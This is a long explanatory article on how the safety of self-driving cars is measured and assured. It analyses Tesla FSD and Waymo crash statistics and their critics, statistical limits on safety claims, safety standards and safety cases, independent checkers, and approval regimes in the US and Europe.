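Delay matters much less when remote staff only advise the car, because the car continues to avoid obstacles while it waits. But an adviser can still cause a serious error, as a Waymo agent did by wrongly answering a car's question about a school bus in Austin. The car could in principle have rejected that answer. Remote staff may become complacent too. If 999 out of 1,000 such questions have the same answer, an agent can easily give that answer to the one exception without looking carefully.

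A Level 4 car can use remote help as long as it can do all the driving and reach a safe stop without it. If the car can wait in a parking space when nobody answers its request, the remote staff only make the service more convenient, but if it blocks a junction or continues on a guess, its safety depends on them. A company that claims full automation should therefore publish how often its cars ask for help, how many miles people drive them remotely, and what the cars do when the connection fails.

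### When many cars call at once

A company can manage with far fewer remote staff than cars only if the cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each needing two minutes of help every five hours, there would be 200 requests an hour, or 400 minutes of work. Seven people could just handle that, and ten would have some time to spare.

If a faulty map update stopped every car at once, the ten people would have 2,000 minutes of work between them, and the last car would wait more than three hours. To help every car within two minutes, the company would need 1,000 people, as many as if each car had a driver.

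An event in the city can also stop many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but it has no such control over a blackout. If the mobile network also fails, remote staff can't help, however many there are, and each car has to get out of the way by itself.

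## How safe have these systems been on the road?

Tesla says that cars using FSD (Supervised) have about a ninth as many serious collisions per mile as the average American car. Waymo says that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Each company calculated its own figure. Outside checks support Waymo's fairly well, but much of Tesla's ninefold advantage comes from comparing unlike things.

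### What a fair comparison needs

A crash rate is a count divided by a distance:

crash rate = crashes / miles driven

To compare robotaxi and human crash rates fairly, researchers have to count the same kinds of crash in both. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that most people wouldn't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that American drivers leave 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported.

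Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is crashed cars per mile. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number would make a robotaxi exactly as safe as the average driver look about 75% worse.

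A fair comparison also requires a similar mix of roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety studies that Tesla prepared to support approval in Europe, reports that highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles in 2025 and 46% of manually driven miles in newer Teslas. Suppose, with invented rates, that every car has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on highways and 0.8 elsewhere. FSD would average 0.42 and manual driving 0.52. FSD would look about a fifth safer, although the two would be equally safe on every road.

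The cars being compared should be of similar age, because newer ones brake automatically and protect people better. The drivers should be similar as well, and both groups must have driven enough miles for chance differences to even out.

### Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

Over the twelve months covered by Tesla's October 2026 report, cars in North America drove 9.48 billion miles on FSD and had 1,579 "major collisions", in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. The distances below come from Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, and the last column shows them as rates.

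| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 0.17 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 0.49 |
| Older Tesla driven manually, without them | 845,915 | 1.18 |
| American average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 1.51 |

Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, whoever was at fault.

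The ninefold claim compares the first row with the last. But people who drive newer Teslas manually do about three times better than Tesla's figure for the US average, so FSD does about three times better than they do.

### The critics' case

In May 2026, Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters published an investigation of these statistics. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised its findings in a June letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

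The senators' best objection is that Tesla defines a crash differently for its own cars than for the American average. It counts its own collisions in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, but estimates the average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away. A car can need towing after a crash that set off no airbag, so the human rate comes out too high. Tesla says on its methodology page that it chose this sample because the alternatives were further from its own definition, as one covers mostly property-damage crashes and another only fatal ones. The senators reply that the government has a separate category for airbag crashes.

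Waymo's data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Waymo estimates from police reports that human drivers in its cities have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own car's airbag goes off. Tesla's figure for the American average is much higher, at 1.51, even though it covers all roads and crashes are more frequent on city streets than on highways. If the average were 1.06, FSD's advantage would be about sixfold. The true figure is uncertain because police reports miss some airbag crashes and Tesla also counts other restraints.

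The second objection is about the age of the vehicles being compared, since the average vehicle on North American roads is more than 12 years old. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* criticised an earlier edition of Tesla's report partly for this reason and called it "marketing puffery". Tesla's own table supports him, since manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as those without.

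The senators also object to the five-second rule, because NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A driver might take over from FSD in a bad position and crash eight seconds later, and Tesla would count that as manual driving. But a 30-second window would also include crashes that the driver caused alone, half a mile after switching FSD off. Tesla could publish counts for both windows.

Finally, Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys a car's communications. This affects the comparison with the American average more than the comparison with manually driven Teslas, which can lose their connection too. But Tesla's count isn't obviously too low. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, counts 950 airbag crashes among the driver-assistance reports in NHTSA's data for January to September. Tesla's 1,579 major collisions in a year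 is a higher monthly rate, although it also covers Canada and Mexico.

Reuters also spoke to former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars. They described FSD hitting a concrete wall and nearly striking children. These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but they don't show how rare the failures are, because the workers reviewed problem clips all day.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

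As Tesla says, the most direct comparison is within its own fleet, because the definition of a crash and the sensors are the same for FSD and manual driving. *Article 39* also breaks the results down by type of road. In 2025, cars with the newer AI4 computer had 69% fewer major collisions on FSD than when driven manually on main through roads, 50% fewer on busier local streets and 40% fewer on minor ones.

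Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off before a snowstorm or an awkward junction, in which case the hardest miles count as manual driving.

Results also differ by region. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* reports 40% fewer collisions on FSD than on manual driving in Australia and New Zealand, over 160 million kilometres. That distance implies about 90 collisions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 51% fewer. The reduction for minor collisions in North America is 61%. techAU also notes that Zurich's Australian insurance business now offers a discount to drivers who use FSD. An insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, so the discount is modest independent support, though it comes through a Tesla insurance programme and may be partly marketing.

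Motorhead argues that FSD's miles per collision have recently fallen. At least part of such a decline could come from harder roads, because the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between the November 2025 and October 2026 reports.

Overall, the evidence makes it likely that a Tesla on FSD with a supervising driver has fewer serious collisions than a similar Tesla driven manually. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and a ninefold reduction is not a credible estimate.

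### The driver's share of the record

FSD's collision rate measures the software and the supervising driver together, so it is weak evidence of how safe the software is alone. If every major collision began with an FSD error that the driver failed to correct, and drivers missed one error in ten, FSD alone would have a major collision every 600,000 miles, slightly more often than the American average that Tesla reports. If drivers missed one in 100, it would have one every 60,000 miles. Tesla's published data are consistent with both rates. Other road users cause some of the collisions, so this calculation overstates how often FSD alone would crash. To narrow the range, Tesla would need to publish takeovers as well as crashes.

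Tesla makes a similar point in *Article 39*, where it tells regulators that the system is safe partly because the driver can take over. That is a reasonable argument for approving a supervised product, but it also means that miles driven with a supervisor can't show that the car is ready to drive without one.

### What outsiders can count

Carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving driver assistance, but not how many miles their cars drove, so the reports give a crash count but not a crash rate. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and had blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

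Tesla crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Teslas cover about 790 million miles on FSD in an average month, so four fatal crashes would be about one per 200 million miles. Adding the unknown number of miles driven on Autopilot would lower that rate. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles, but on a different mix of roads and in much older cars. So the crash count can't show whether FSD is dangerous or safe. The crash descriptions are blacked out, so outsiders also can't tell how many of the crashes began with a software error.

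### The 25-fold claim for version 15

Tesla announced version 15 on 21 November 2026, claiming "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, Tesla applies the same factor to the "critical intervention rate". According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, wrote that version 15 is "25x safer than v14 across the fleet".

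These are three different claims. A network could handle 25 times as many cases in a set of difficult test clips without cutting interventions on the road by that much. Interventions could also fall because drivers had become less watchful. And a 25-fold drop in interventions would not produce a 25-fold drop in crashes, because other people cause some of them. If a tenth of version 14's major collisions were impossible for a Tesla to avoid, perfect software could reduce the total at most tenfold.

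Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or explained how it measured the improvement. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company also gives no starting figure. Going from one intervention per 1,000 miles to one per 25,000 would be welcome but leave the car far from ready to drive alone, whereas going from one per 100,000 miles to one per 2.5 million would be much more significant.

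Test drives can't show how safe these systems are. Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes in which the car braked for a running pedestrian before the driver noticed him. If version 15 needed a critical intervention every 50,000 miles, volunteers logging their trips would have to drive 250,000 miles to see about five interventions.

Tesla can check much faster. Its customers drive about 26 million miles a day on FSD. If a tenth of those miles were on version 15, that would be 78 million miles in a month. At last year's rate, Tesla would expect 13 major collisions in that distance. If version 15 really had 25 times fewer, Tesla would expect about one every two months. Early users may be unusually careful drivers, so Tesla should compare their collision rate on version 15 with their own rate on version 14.

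### Tesla's driverless record

The Robotaxi figures avoid the problem of the supervising driver. Tesla reported 3.11 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

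The Robotaxi comparison uses a better baseline than the FSD report. It draws on crash data from local police, according to the Russian site iXBT's *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). Tesla doesn't seem to have inflated this baseline, which works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. That is slightly below the 3.25 that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, where two thirds of the Robotaxi miles were driven.

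NHTSA's file on automated driving contains 43 crash reports involving Tesla Robotaxis, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide reports that the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and that none happened on a highway. Motorhead counts 19 cars with a safety monitor and 24 that were driverless. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, while mileage was also growing quickly. Remote operators were driving in a few of these driverless crashes.

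Robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about 12 per million miles. The national figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, but it counts only crashes reported to the police. Articles that find Robotaxis several times worse than people, such as one by Fortune (2026), need to account for this difference for their comparisons to be meaningful. The median speed in the 43 crashes was 1 mph, so many were probably bumps that no driver would have reported.

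A more serious conflict is over injuries. Motorhead reports that a driverless crash in August or September put someone in hospital, whereas Tesla reports no injuries. The two may define an injury or a driverless trip differently, but the public accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

### What a clean record can prove

If a car's true crash rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it has no crashes in *n* miles is:

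chance of no crashes = e^(−r × n)

When r × n is 3, this chance is about 5%. A company with no crashes in *n* miles can therefore be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Tesla, 3 divided by 3.11 million miles gives 0.96 crashes per million miles.

The table shows how many miles a company's cars must drive without each kind of crash before it can claim that they have fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The first, second and fourth rates are Tesla's estimates, and the third is Waymo's estimate for Austin. The last is NHTSA's estimate of the national death rate in 2024, about 1.2 per 100 million miles.

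| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 2.9 | 1 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.3 | 2.3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Tesla's record passes the first two tests. Even if there was one injury after all, the upper limit rises only to about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, about half the human estimate. That is a good result for a new service, though Tesla runs it on slow streets. But 3.11 million miles without a recorded injury are almost no evidence about deaths, because the upper limit of 0.96 deaths per million miles is 80 times the human rate. They are also weak evidence about collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, since an average human driver would have about a 60% chance of covering that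 distance without hitting one.

The evidence is even weaker for individual driving conditions. Tesla's Robotaxis drove 113,000 miles in rain. By the rule of three, that distance excludes only injury rates above 27 per million miles in rain, about nine times the average human rate.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same method to deaths. They divided 3 by the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, to get their well-known figure of 275 million miles. The distance required rises as human drivers get safer, but the 2024 death rate is slightly higher than the one they used, so the requirement has fallen to 250 million miles.

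That distance is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would still have some deaths, and its developer would need to show that its lower death rate wasn't luck. If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the car's true rate is 0.96, this would take about 4.5 billion miles.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with police records from the same cities. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and its researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent of which covers 56.7 million miles.

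| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury result is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. If we treat the human estimate as exact and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, the 95% interval is 79% to 85% fewer crashes. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected, so its interval is wider, at about 85% to 99% fewer.

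The injury crashes by type show where the improvement comes from.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo has improved least on rear-end crashes, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. When airbags went off, it was usually only in another vehicle, which is consistent with this. A car can reduce such crashes by braking less abruptly, but it can't prevent them all.

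### Objections to Waymo's comparison

The first objection is that Waymo adjusts the human injury figure upwards for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. If that adjustment is too high for Waymo's cities, the estimated benefit is too large. Without it, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but this explains little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

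Other differences are harder to remove. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo doesn't adjust the comparison for time of day, and its cities get almost no snow. Some of its cars travel empty between rides, so there are fewer people in them to injure, although this can't explain the airbag results.

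The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation on met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with an interval of about 59% to 75% that accounts only for chance. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

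The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the study covered few miles. In Waymo's own data, the rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 90% below the human rate. The two studies count different crashes over different years, which may account for much of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to distrust any single percentage for a city.

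IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish the miles their cars drove without a driver. It also warned that federal crash data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero would only just have been convincing evidence that Waymo is safer. The record is not zero, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

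That crash doesn't suggest that the Waymo drove badly, but a fair count has to include it, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. The strong result on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because serious injuries and deaths usually have similar causes. It doesn't prove that the death rate is lower, since a system could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

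### Why each update weakens the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while the miles add up, but the companies keep changing the software. Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 began with an update that August, so people could not have foreseen it from a good record before then.

Earlier miles still count for something, because a new version usually shares most of its design and training data with the old one. One way to express this is to give them a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

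useful miles = miles on the new version + w × earlier miles

If an update only fixes a spelling mistake on the passenger screen, *w* is close to 1, but if it replaces the network, *w* could be much lower. Engineers have to estimate *w* by testing the two versions against each other, because the crash statistics come from the old version.

Waymo pools all its driverless miles, explaining that dividing them by software version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's past effect on safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter. If it replaced its driving network every six weeks, each version would cover roughly 25 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would rule out only death rates above 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate.

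Tesla's record has the same problem to a greater degree. In July the company claimed 380,000 driverless miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, so almost nine tenths of its 3.11 million miles date from the following three months. The 9.48 billion FSD miles were driven before version 15. If version 15 is as different as Tesla claims, those miles are weaker evidence of how safely it drives.

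## How can a learned driver be shown to be safe before it is allowed on the road?

A new version of a driving system has no crash record, and it must be driven millions of miles to measure its injury rate and hundreds of millions to measure its death rate. Developers need other evidence before they release it. Car engineers normally write down what each part must do and test whether it does. This works well for brakes but not for a driving network, because nobody has written down how the network should respond to each image.

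### Why brakes are easier to check

UN rules require a car's brakes to stop it from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Engineers can work out from that figure how hard the pads must press and how much heat the discs must withstand, then test each part separately. They also need only a few tests, because braking changes smoothly with speed. A car that stops well from 60 and 100 km/h will also stop well from 80.

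The requirement "recognise a school bus" can't be stated as a measurement, such as a distance of 70 metres. An engineer can write it in words but can't define a bus in pixels, so the training examples take the place of a definition. Engineers also can't find the parameters responsible for buses and inspect them separately. A few tests prove less than they would for a measurable requirement, because a network that recognises a bus in sunshine and in shade may still miss one that is half in sunshine and half in shade.

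### Four standards

Four published standards cover different parts of the problem. American law doesn't require companies to follow any of them.

**ISO 26262** (2011, revised in 2018) deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily a person could keep control. For the highest rating, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one in 100 million hours. The standard doesn't cover a network that misses a bus's stop arm while every chip works perfectly. The control rating is also a poor fit for driver assistance, because a company can lower a hazard's rating by assuming that the driver will step in, although drivers often fail to.

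**ISO 21448** (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when low sun hides the stop arm. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce both the known dangers and the unknown ones. The difficulty is estimating how many remain unknown. A formula from statistics gives a rough answer:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises seen

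If a fleet has logged 10,000 surprises, and 400 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 4% of future surprises will be of a new kind. The estimate fails if the company moves to a new city or if some surprises go unnoticed.

Under **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, developers must set safety requirements for the training data as well as the network. For example, they might specify which types of bus the recordings should include and in what light. But they can check the data only for categories they thought of. If children were standing beside nearly every recorded bus with flashing lights, the network might learn to stop for the children rather than the lights. It could then drive past a bus whose passengers were still inside.

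**UL 4600** (2020) is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires independent assessment and measurements after release. It sets no minimum performance and favours no particular design, so it can be applied to a learned network. However, a well-organised safety case can still rest on a false assumption.

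### A safety case for school buses

One branch of a safety case might begin with the claim that, in the cities where it operates, the car illegally passes a stopped school bus less than once in a million encounters. If the fleet meets 5,000 such buses a week (an invented figure), that rate allows about one violation every four years. The claim needs several others to support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
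|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its signals | Tests on recordings held back from training, sorted by light, weather and distance | Unusual buses missing from the recordings |
| It stops and stays stopped | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with a real bus | Another goal, such as clearing the road, might override the stop |
| Remote staff can't wrongly send it on | Trials in which staff receive unclear images | Staff may become careless after many easy questions |
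| It applies the right law | A legal review for each state and type of road | Errors in the map, such as a missing median |

For the simulations, engineers could combine 2 directions of approach, 5 road layouts, 4 kinds of light, 3 kinds of weather, 4 states of the bus's signals and 3 degrees of obstruction. This gives 1,440 combinations before they add other traffic. If they ran each one 100 times with small variations and saw no violations, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 48,000. This bound holds only if the simulator is accurate and its mix of scenes matches the mix on real roads.

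Test cars with a specialist behind the wheel might meet 3,000 stopped buses in a few months. If the cars handled every one correctly, that would show a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the claimed rate is a thousand times lower. Neither kind of test can establish the claim by itself. The rest of the argument must come from the design, such as a second safeguard that works when the first fails.

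Engineers should also list the ways the safety claim could be false even if all their evidence is correct. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a rule about priority vehicles and, in one case, a remote agent's wrong answer. Testing only whether the car could recognise a bus would have missed both causes.

After release, the company should count every encounter and decide in advance what would disprove the claim. At the claimed rate, the chance of two or more violations in the first year is only about 3%, so after a second violation the company should withdraw the claim and keep its cars away from school buses until it finds the cause. It should also count near misses, such as a car that starts moving while the stop arm is out, because these will reveal a problem sooner.

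### Waymo's framework and Koopman's criticisms

Waymo has published more about its method than most developers. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo divide hazards into those that come from the car's hardware and software design, its behaviour on the road, and the running of the service. Their later paper on approving releases describes a dozen criteria for each new version, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law.

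One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In simulations of real fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model driver is a better benchmark than the average driver, but Waymo ran the comparison itself, and the percentages are consistent with 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, a difference of only two.

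Waymo does not appear to have published the full safety case for any release, so outsiders can judge its method but not most of the evidence. The method also did not prevent the release of the August 2025 update that caused the trouble with school buses.

Philip Koopman, a longtime Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks the industry relies too much on comparisons with the average human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a lower total of deaths can hide a shift of risk onto other people. To use invented numbers, robotaxis could cut a city's total road deaths from 100 to 80 while raising pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30.

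Koopman also argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. He and the legal scholar William Widen propose that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. A company whose car ran a red light could not then defend itself by citing the millions of miles its cars had driven safely.

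Koopman's other main criticism is of companies that drive until something goes wrong and then patch the fault. That works if the same few problems keep recurring, but if most surprises are of a new kind, each patch fixes something that may never happen again. He wants companies to follow the published standards and let independent experts check that they have.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They calculated that waiting could lead to many more deaths, because human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it applies only to cars that are safer than human drivers, which the safety case has to show.

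### Independent safety layers

Engineers can reduce how much they need to prove about a network by adding a simpler program that checks its planned path. Koopman and Michael Wagner recommended this arrangement in 2016. The network can be as complicated as necessary, as long as the checker can block a dangerous path and is simple enough to test by ordinary methods.

A well-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One rule sets the gap to the car in front. In simplified form:

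gap ≥ v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *t* its reaction time and *b* its braking deceleration. The car in front travels at speed *u* and could brake as hard as *B*. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, *t* is half a second, *b* is 6 metres per second squared and *B* is 8, the gap must be at least 34 metres. If the network plans to follow at 25 metres, the checker makes the car drop back.

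The gap the rule requires depends on the assumptions behind it. If engineers allow for a wet road and assume the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the gap grows to 71 metres, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. More optimistic assumptions let the car fit into traffic better but give it less protection.

A checker also needs accurate positions for the objects around the car. If the network places a car at 60 metres when it is 30 metres ahead, a checker that uses the same estimate will approve the network's path. Suppose the network misses one hazard in 10,000 and a separate detector misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, one hazard in a million will get past both. If glare affects both, and the detector misses a fifth of the hazards that the network misses, the figure rises to one in 50,000. The value of Waymo's validation layer therefore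 depends partly on how much it shares with the main model.

When the checker rejects a path, the car needs a safe alternative. Stopping is usually the simplest, but stopping in a fast freeway lane creates a new danger. The checker can also only enforce the rules its engineers wrote. With the gap rule alone, it would let a car drive past a stopped school bus as long as the car kept a safe distance.

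### Approval in the United States

Countries differ in who examines a company's evidence and when. The table shows the main routes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Who examines the evidence | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it chooses | NHTSA checks after release | Crash reports and investigation letters, often with parts blacked out |
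| US exemption | NHTSA | Before use | The terms, and the petition for a commercial exemption |
| EU approval of FSD | RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, then other states | Before use, then monthly | Summaries, but not the test criteria or results |
| UN automated-driving rules | A national authority where approval is required | Before sale and during use | The rules, but not necessarily the company's evidence |
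| Britain | The transport department and its agencies | Before use | A register of authorised vehicles |
| China | The industry ministry and test bodies | Before sale | The standards and approved models |

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards. These cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but include no test of how well software drives. Tesla could therefore release version 15 of FSD without showing NHTSA any evidence first. States control driverless services. California issues permits in stages, while Texas relies largely on the company's own statement that its cars can obey traffic law.

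Even the equipment rules are hard to apply to a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because NHTSA wrote many of them for cars with a human driver. NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab concerns how Tesla certified that the car meets these rules, and the agency does not appear to have published a result.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has been through such an inquiry. In 2022 it self-certified a car that has no steering wheel, and NHTSA then questioned the basis for the certification. In August 2025 the agency closed the case and gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the cars on public roads. In return, Zoox had to remove its statements that the cars met all the federal standards. Carrying paying passengers requires a different exemption, which has traditionally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. A similar limit could matter to Tesla, which has already registered more than a thousand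 Cybercabs.

NHTSA also proposed on 23 October to drop requirements for manual light controls that an automated car doesn't need, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). But passing the audit would show only that the Cybercab has the right equipment, and no federal test checks whether it drives safely.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

In the European Union, an authority must approve a car's systems before customers can use them. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination. The approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands.

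*ADAS L2 developments* (2026), by RDW's Ramon Gouweleeuw and Harm Jan Mostert, explains why FSD did not fit UN Regulation 171, the international rules for driver assistance. An end-to-end network sometimes can't be held to fixed limits in real traffic, and it may behave differently when a tester repeats a manoeuvre. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology doesn't fit the rules and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

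Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme included more than 4,500 track scenarios and covered more than 400 requirements. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the agency made over 1,000 test runs of its own, spent more than 3,000 hours testing, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW compared cars using FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

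This is much more outside scrutiny than FSD received in the United States before its release, but 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is too little to compare serious crashes, because manually driven Teslas in North America go about 2 million miles between major collisions. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, says that Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking and horn use. Researchers told Reuters that some of these are poor indicators of crash risk. Tesla's own engineers drove the FSD cars while ordinary owners drove the others, so part of any difference may come from the drivers.

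Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice and RDW proposed reducing the depth of its review. It is unclear from The News's summary whether RDW did so. RDW says it assesses every manufacturer objectively and independently.

Popa reports that RDW sealed the review at Tesla's request, so the public can't check it. RDW says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, which limits what it can release. RDW also changed its public conclusion slightly, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" after a parliamentary debate in June. The second wording is closer to what Article 39 requires.

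By then, according to RDW, nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. At Tesla's North American rate, cars on FSD would have two or three major collisions in that distance, so having none would not be surprising. RDW now requires Tesla to report on safety monthly instead of annually, which should provide better evidence if RDW publishes the results.

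### Recognition by other countries

Other EU states may accept the Dutch approval before the whole union votes on it. Eleven had done so by early December, including Belgium and Slovenia, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). Italy was the latest, but it still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), described active monitoring by the driver as the system's main way of managing risk. It worried that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grab it, perhaps while the system is turning it. Finland later accepted the approval, but Traficom has said that this doesn't commit it to voting in favour.

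Speed has caused the most disagreement. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. When a Belgian road-safety group tested FSD in Brussels in July, the car broke the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 stretches. In November, Tesla cut the margin to 10% and changed the system's name in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, says Regulation 171 forbids any such preset margin.

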